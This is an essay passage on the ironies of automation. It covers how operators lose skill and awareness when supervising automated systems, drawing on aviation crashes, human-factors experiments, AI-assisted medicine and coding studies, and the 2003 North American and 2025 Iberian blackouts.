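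Apart from the speed readings, the aircraft was working normally. The pilots should have held a nose angle and engine power that would produce a safe speed whatever the instruments showed. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer knew what the aircraft was doing. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not seen what led to the stall and had to work it out from instruments that seemed to make no sense. The pilot flying held the nose up for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

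The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. Its designers had programmed the computer to reject speed measurements below a certain limit as invalid, and to silence the stall warning when it did. The aircraft fell at such a steep angle to the air that the measured speed dropped below this limit and the warning stopped. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, and when he pulled back, it stopped. The cockpit had no instrument that directly showed the aircraft's angle to the air.

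The accident matches Bainbridge's description of a bad takeover, with an abrupt handover, a misleading display and no time to think. It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skill, because French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained for false airspeed readings at high altitude, or for flying by hand there. They may never have had the skill. The gap was easy to overlook because the autopilot almost always flies that part of the journey.

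A handover like this does not have to end badly. The investigators studied 13 other flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Several crews departed from the recommended procedure, but all the crews kept control.

### Catching up with the plant

Even a perfectly skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing before she can act sensibly. Bainbridge pointed out that operators keep conclusions in their heads, such as which tank will need attention soon and which of their earlier actions has yet to take effect, rather than a list of current readings. Reaching these conclusions takes time, and operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act before she has had time to reach them.

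Automation can also hide a trend that would have warned the operator. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance so well that the pilot didn't notice it. When the autopilot reached its limit, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge called this kind of masking camouflage, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

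Psychologists use the term *situation awareness* for an operator's ability to notice the relevant data, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured it while people chose routes in a navigation task, with computer help ranging from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make their next decision. Those under full automation could still report the basic data but understood less well what they meant. Since everyone had the same information available, Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was passivity.

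Drivers show a similar delay. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily. Drivers can have both hands on the wheel long before that, so how quickly they respond to an alarm is a poor measure of whether they are ready to take control.

If passivity is the cause, it should matter which parts of a job the computer takes over. Kaber and Endsley tested this with 30 students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before they reached the centre. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to the person or the computer in ten ways. In some trials, the computer handed full control back to the student without warning for a minute at a time.

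While the automation worked, the students did best when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer boxes when both they and the computer generated options, possibly because comparing two sets of suggestions takes effort. The fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that taking the person out of carrying out the task made recovery worse when the automation failed, so the kind of help that most improved ordinary performance also had a drawback.

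Other researchers have called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, define it as a prediction that more automation improves performance while everything works and damages it more when the automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens and two other colleagues had tested the prediction in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. In each one they ranked the conditions by how much the computer did and compared that ranking with the results. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 that every increase went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern:

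| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The finding in the first row is by far the most secure. The results behind the other rows varied considerably. Of the nine experiments in the second row, five showed the predicted harm, three showed almost no relationship and one showed the opposite effect.

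The trade-off seemed sharpest where the computer went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlations with performance were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is weak evidence for a design rule. A plausible explanation for the trade-off is that people who only approve the computer's choice can stop thinking about what the data mean, which they could not do if they had to choose the action themselves.

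Most participants in these experiments were students with a few hours' training at most, and operators with years of experience may behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the effect among professional operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator, using a computerised system that could carry out varying amounts of a test procedure for them. More automation did not impair the operators' handling of a fault, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had sided with Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to a control room.

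Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested how operators manage when the computerised system fails, because the fault was in a plant valve and the system kept working. Better assistance could be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. These are good objections to treating the experiment as a refutation, but there is still no evidence that experienced control-room crews suffer from the effect.

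### Checking a computer that decides better

Supervisors also have to notice when the automation has failed. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from the 1940s which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do this job instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit without the flaps and slats extended, and the plane crashed, killing all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley report that the crew relied on a warning system that failed to operate.

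Making supervisors write down readings at regular intervals doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators have less reason to look, so they become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum.

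Bainbridge's deeper objection applies even to a supervisor who never gets bored. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

Suppose a computer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. A supervisor who works out each answer for herself is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the computer's. She will catch 9 of its 10 errors, but she will also disagree with about 99 of its 990 correct decisions. Only 9 of her 108 objections are justified, so if she overrules the computer every time they disagree, the number of errors rises from 10 to 100. If she never overrules it, her checking corrects none of its errors.

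Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, though many of the experiments involved brief tasks and people who had little reason to learn when to trust the system.

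The argument has a gap, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A supervisor who could never work out the best settings for a cooling plant can still see that a room is too hot. In the example above, she would do far better if she objected only when a decision broke a rule she was sure of. Bainbridge allowed for this in writing that operators can judge only at some "meta-level" whether a computer's decisions are acceptable. The supervisor's usefulness then depends on how well she can recognise an unacceptable result, which takes some understanding of the plant, though not necessarily the same understanding as the computer's.

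### Safer on the whole

Flying has become much safer over the decades in which pilots handed their work to computers, so none of this means that automation has made complex machines more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death for air passengers worldwide was about one per 350,000 boardings in the decade starting in 1968 and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, almost forty times lower.

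Better engines, radar, collision warnings and training account for part of the improvement, but the trend would be hard to explain if automation's harm to pilots' skills outweighed its benefits. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in 2022 that American regions with more industrial robots had fewer injuries at work, which is consistent with robots taking over dangerous physical tasks. But those regions also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, so the overall effect on workers' health was less clear.

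A safer system and a less capable supervisor are quite compatible. Let *m* be the risk of a fatal accident on a flight that people control by hand, *r* the risk when the automation works, *p* the chance that it fails during the flight, and *f* the risk once it has failed. Automation makes flying safer if

(1 − *p*) · *r* + *p* · *f* < *m*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that manual flight has 10 fatal accidents per million flights, automated flight has 1 when the automation works, and the automation fails on one flight in 10,000. Automation is then safer overall as long as crews lose fewer than about 9 per cent of the aircraft in which it fails. Crews could therefore get much worse at taking over before anyone noticed it in the total number of accidents. Improving their ability to take over could also save lives, even when that total is low.

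Automation can also help a supervisor think. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to consider what to do. A supervisor's understanding therefore depends partly on how she uses the time that automation frees up, as Casner's work on pilots whose minds wandered also suggests.

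### Skills borrowed from the past

Finally, Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, a company could automate for twenty years without any visible loss and discover the problem only when its older staff retired.

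This claim is harder to test than the others, because it requires comparing generations that differ in many other ways. Casner and colleagues did not test it, since all their pilots had first learned to fly by hand. They warned that their reassuring result about manual skills might not hold if future training emphasised those skills less. AI systems now allow a quicker test, because they have reached some professions while some workers already had the skill and others were still learning it.

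Doctors who look for growths in the bowel belong to the first group. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark suspicious areas on the video screen, and randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths when they use it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software, comparing the three months before it was introduced with the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648.

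That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused it, a skill built over thousands of procedures had weakened within months. But nobody assigned the patients at random, and the second group may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may also have been busier, because the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period. Even with the software on, doctors in that period found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it before. Fading skill cannot easily explain that unless the software was little help to begin with, which favours the other explanations. The study is weak evidence of how fast doctors lose their skill, but it justifies running a better one.

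Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment on the second group, people still learning, and published the results in January 2026. They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete short tasks with a software library they had not used before, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had worked by hand scored 67 per cent on average, and those who had used AI scored 50 per cent. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

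The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI needs most. Participants who had the assistant write the code or fix their errors generally scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it for explanations or conceptual help scored 65 per cent or more. Participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

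This study is the clearest evidence for Bainbridge's view that knowledge comes from use. But participants took the quiz straight after about an hour of tasks, and nobody tested whether the AI users would have caught up over several weeks of ordinary work. The AI users also had an assistant that answered questions in a chat window, whereas programmers increasingly supervise systems that write and test large amounts of code on their own. Programmers who work this way do less themselves and have far more to check.

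In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, reported that one engineer had supervised the translation of 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A study of code review at the technology company Cisco led to the advice that reviewers should read no more than about 500 lines an hour if they want to find the defects. At that speed, reading the translation once would take about 107 ten-hour days, so the engineer could have read only about a tenth of it carefully in the time available.

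The title of a study by He and colleagues from the same month, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describes the difficulty. In this version of Bainbridge's problem, the supervisor may be able to judge each line but has no time to. A supervisor who instead reads the model's written account of its reasoning is again limited to what the system displays, like an operator who relies on a panel.

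A translation is well suited to supervision at this speed, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The engineer can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, much as the cooling-plant supervisor can check the temperature without following the calculation. Such tests reveal only the differences somebody thought to test for. Passing them also does not ensure that anyone knows the new code well enough to repair it, since nobody learned its structure by writing it, as the original programmers did with the old code.

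## Can an understanding of the whole be kept or restored?

The engineer who supervised that translation could still learn how the new code works by studying it, given enough time. A plant's owner can likewise give its operators time to learn. Simulator practice can maintain their skills for the situations it includes. Designers and regulators have also tried displays that show how the whole plant fits together, jobs devoted to understanding it, and crews whose combined knowledge exceeds that of any one member.

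### Showing the whole on the display

In the 1970s the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied how technicians find faults in electronic equipment. They kept switching between what a part was and what it was for. Rasmussen later arranged such descriptions in an *abstraction hierarchy* of five levels, all describing the same plant. With the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente, he turned the hierarchy into a method called ecological interface design. The name comes from James Gibson's ecological psychology, the study of how people directly see what their surroundings allow them to do.

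The test case was DURESS, a simulated heating plant. Two pumps send cold water through a network of valves into two heated tanks, and the operator has to deliver a set flow from each tank at a set temperature.

| Level | What it describes in the heating plant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Enough water from each tank, at the right temperature |
| Balances | Mass and energy entering, stored and leaving |
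| Processes | Pumping, storing and heating water |
| Equipment | The settings and condition of pumps, valves and heaters |
| Physical form | Where each component is and what it looks like |

Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how the plant achieves it. A conventional display shows the purposes and the equipment, so the operator has to work out the balances herself. An ecological display draws the balances, for instance by placing the inflow above the tank and the outflow below, and joining the two flows with a line whose slope shows how fast the tank's level should be changing.

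The balances are useful because they hold whatever has gone wrong. For a tank with volume *V*,

d*V*/d*t* = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres a second enter and 7 leave, the volume should grow by 3 litres a second. If it grows by only 1, then 2 litres a second are leaving by a route the display does not show, or a sensor is wrong. The operator can notice this even if no designer thought of that leak. The operator can check energy in the same way. Heating 7 litres a second from 10 °C to 40 °C takes about 4.2 × 7 × 30 = 882 kilowatts, so if the heater supplies this much and the water still cools, that suggests a fault.

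In early experiments, people diagnosed faults more accurately when the screen showed the balances than when it showed only the targets and the equipment. Vicente's group then ran a much longer study, in which six people operated the plant almost every working day for six months. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes the tasks, which included starting the plant, shutting it down and managing routine and unusual faults. Three of the operators used an ecological display and three used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and at the end they swapped displays.

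In normal operation, the two groups were about equally fast on average, but people with the conventional display occasionally took twice as long as usual to start the plant, even after five months. The group with the ecological display detected faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because only three people used each display and individuals differed widely.

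The display did not help everyone. *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1998) examined what the six had learned about how the plant worked. Those who thought about what the graphics meant came to understand how the plant's functions were related. Someone who only learned which shapes to aim for, without thinking about the balances they represented, could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

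Results with professionals have been more limited. In 2008 Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a nuclear simulator. The displays improved situation awareness mainly in events that the plant's design had not allowed for, which are the ones that matter here, and mostly while the crews were still detecting the problem.

Instruments are a large part of the cost. Where a sensor is missing, a computer can calculate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level, but then the figures always balance, and a leak looks like ordinary outflow. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that people using an ecological display diagnosed failures less well when the simulated plant had only the minimum of sensors. An engineer also has to understand the plant well enough to draw the hierarchy, and the method passes on to operators only the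 understanding that the engineer put into the drawing.

### An engineer on every shift

After Three Mile Island, the NRC chose a quicker remedy. From 1980 it required American nuclear plants to have a *shift technical advisor*, who had an engineering degree or similar education, as well as training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor did not work the controls, and was meant to be free to check whether the readings made sense together.

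The NRC meant the advisor role as a stopgap until operators had better training and control rooms had better displays. Advisors had little to do on an ordinary shift, had often spent less time running the plant than the people they advised, and could not give orders. In 1985 the NRC let companies combine the role with that of a senior operator, and said it preferred that arrangement. The combined post gives the advice more authority, but in an emergency the same person must also direct a crew, which makes it harder to consider the plant as a whole. By 2021 the NRC had approved a staffing plan for NuScale's small reactors with no separate advisor.

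It is hard to tell how much the advisors helped. No American power reactor has melted its core since 1979, but the industry also rewrote its emergency procedures, rebuilt its simulators and changed its training in the same years. The staffing cost is clearer, because covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and training.

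### The blackout of August 2003

An electricity grid is too large for one company's control room, so North American grids have had regional coordinators who watch several companies at once. Both company operators and regional coordinators failed in the blackout of 14 August 2003. A US-Canadian task force traced its start to the Ohio territory of a company called FirstEnergy.

At 14:14 a software fault stopped the company's alarms. The operators got no warning of the fault and took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of their high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, the first while carrying less than half its rated load. Just after 16:05 another line disconnected under the extra load, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

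Other people had some of the information that the operators lacked. A neighbouring company telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it and did not conclude that their alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had failed, but they did not know that the alarms had stopped, and they did not warn the control room. The operators did not begin to realise that something was wrong with their computers until about 15:40.

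The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to see what FirstEnergy could not. It used a state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. The operator of the two leaking tanks does something similar when working out each level from the total. That day the program failed to reach a solution. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. The program later failed again because nobody had entered the outage of a line outside MISO's area. It was working properly again about two minutes before the final cascade.

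So a person whose job is to see the whole depends on a display, which can fail at the same time as everyone else's. The coordinators also lacked clear joint procedures for a problem on the border between two regions. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards to replace the voluntary ones.

Europe set up regional coordination centres in 2022. They build common models of the grid, analyse its security and calculate how much power can cross borders, according to *RCC reporting obligations in 2024* (2025) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. ACER's proposed rules describe the centres as advisers whose recommendations each national grid operator can accept or reject, while remaining responsible for security in its own area (ACER, 2025). The nuclear advisors were in much the same position.

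### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). The blackout was the first in Europe to result from voltage that was too high rather than too low.

The explanation depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it.

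Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to swing, first for about five minutes and then for another three. Following an agreed procedure, operators reconnected spare lines and cut exports to France, and the swings died away. But these steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

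At 12:32 the voltage on the main grid was within limits and the situation looked stable. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which also disconnected several wind and solar plants. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Twenty-seven seconds later, Spain and Portugal were completely separated from the European grid.

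The operators could see some of what they needed:

| What mattered | What the Spanish control room had |
|---|---|
| Voltage on the main grid | Live readings, within limits until the last seconds |
| Reactive power needed, compared with what generators supplied | No live comparison |
| Voltage in the private networks that link groups of plants to the grid | No live readings |
| Output of small rooftop solar systems | Largely unmonitored |
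| The voltage at which each plant would disconnect | Rules that some plants' settings did not follow |

pv magazine reports the missing comparison of reactive power. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, describes the private networks, which dozens of plants with different owners may share. Some plant owners did not know the readings from the network that connected them either. Security studies normally test whether the grid survives the loss of any one element, and they treated these plants as independent, although one high voltage could disconnect a whole group. A regional coordinator applying that test to a larger map would have missed the same weakness.

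The instruments showed warning signs too. EPRI, an American research institute, notes that voltage that morning reacted unusually strongly to changes in generation and to the operators' own actions. Experts disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen the result. Bialek's paper calls the interaction between the swings and the voltage unexpected, but in slides on why the response was slow, Bialek (2026) stressed that the rise in voltage itself was not. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) goes further and says that the conditions should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. These views are compatible, because engineers knew that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage but could not tell from that how close many separately owned plants were to disconnecting.

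Seeing more would have been little use without the means to act. Spanish wind and solar plants received reactive power instructions by email and had days to carry them out, whereas Portuguese plants above a certain size received live settings. Staff connected Spain's reactors by hand. Morão reports that the plants lost near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, the unit of reactive power, while 2,700 megavars of reactor capacity in the south stood disconnected. Nobody could have connected that capacity within 27 seconds, but operators had about eleven minutes between the end of the swings and the first large loss, and an automatic switch would have needed less time.

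The panel recommended such switches, along with live displays of reactive power reserves. Its simulations showed that larger reserves could have prevented the collapse, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The inquiry is the best available test of whether a group can understand a grid by combining what its members know. After ten months, with data from several countries, the experts could explain how the parts had interacted, but not why most of the plants in the last wave before the collapse had disconnected. Some owners had kept no fault records.

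### What a crew knows together

The American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins thought that some of a crew's knowledge lies outside its members' heads. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he followed the pilots of an MD-80 airliner as they slowed to land. The wings need flaps at low speed, and the lowest safe speed at each flap setting depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilots read the weight from an instrument, found the card for that weight in a booklet, and moved small markers around the rims of their airspeed dials to the speeds on the card. After that, they didn't have to remember the speeds, only to see where the needle was relative to the next marker. The pilot who was not flying called out any difference.

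Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. His approach is known as *distributed cognition*. Each pilot can check the other's markers, which catches many slips but not a mistake in the figures they both use. In 2009 the crew of an Emirates Airbus leaving Melbourne calculated their take-off from a weight that was 100 tonnes too low because of a typing error, and several cross-checks missed it. The aircraft struck its tail on the runway and took off with difficulty, but returned safely.

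A group can sometimes work out something that no member knew. Hutchins was on the bridge of a US Navy ship when its gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour. To plot the ship's position from landmarks, the team now had to correct each bearing for the magnetic compass, which takes three additions. Three landmarks take nine additions if each bearing is corrected separately, but only five if someone first works out the ship's true heading and reuses it. After about thirty bearings, two of the men had settled into an efficient way of dividing the sums. Hutchins argued that they were using it before either could have described it.

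In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for similar abilities in larger organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, where jets land every minute or so on a crowded deck and much of the crew is very young and soon moves on. Experienced sailors trained newcomers constantly, several people watched each landing, and at busy moments decisions passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Anyone could halt flight operations. When one seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in, every aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land, and he received a commendation the next day.

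The Berkeley group called these *high-reliability organisations* and saw them as evidence against Perrow's claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable. This kind of knowledge is expensive to maintain because it requires spare staff, continual training and a willingness to stop work when a tool is lost.

### Interactions that nobody has foreseen

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that little can be learned from the carriers about systems like a nuclear plant. The Navy can delay or divert aircraft, at least in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited. In the story of the lost tool, the diverted jets had somewhere else to land. Air traffic control, another of those researchers' examples, is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely affect one another.

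Dulac and colleagues also object to how the researchers chose their cases. They point out that La Porte and a colleague described people in these organisations as deciding with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Perrow's theory is about systems whose interactions nobody fully understands, so the aircraft carriers cannot refute it. Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with the Space Shuttle, whose engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank at launch but still did not fully understand why. Carriers are also not especially safe, since their landings have a relatively high accident rate.

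This criticism is mostly convincing, but if a system stops counting as complex once people understand it, no organisation could ever show that it had learned to manage a complex one. Carriers have changed slowly over some 75 years, which has given their crews time to learn, often from accidents. Crews may understand the deck because of that time, rather than because the deck was simple from the start.

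On that reading, a group knows about the interactions it has already met, and its knowledge keeps up as long as the system changes more slowly than people learn. Traditional grids took about a century to mature, but grids no longer change that slowly. Bialek recalls that around 2010 engineers agreed that wind and solar power could not safely exceed about 20 to 25 per cent of a system's supply. The limit in Ireland is now 80 per cent.

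A crew can still discover a new interaction while it is happening, as the navigation team did over dozens of attempts, but it needs time to try things, which the Spanish operators did not have. When there is no time, the protection has to work without a diagnosis. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which help no matter why the ship is sinking. After 1979, American nuclear plants similarly rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure or too little water in the core, so that operators could protect the core before they knew what had failed.

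Even protection of this kind is designed around an assumption about what will go wrong. Spain and Portugal had automatic equipment to disconnect customers when the grid's frequency fell, which normally means that generation is short. On 28 April it worked as designed, but the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that leaving them connected would not have prevented the blackout.
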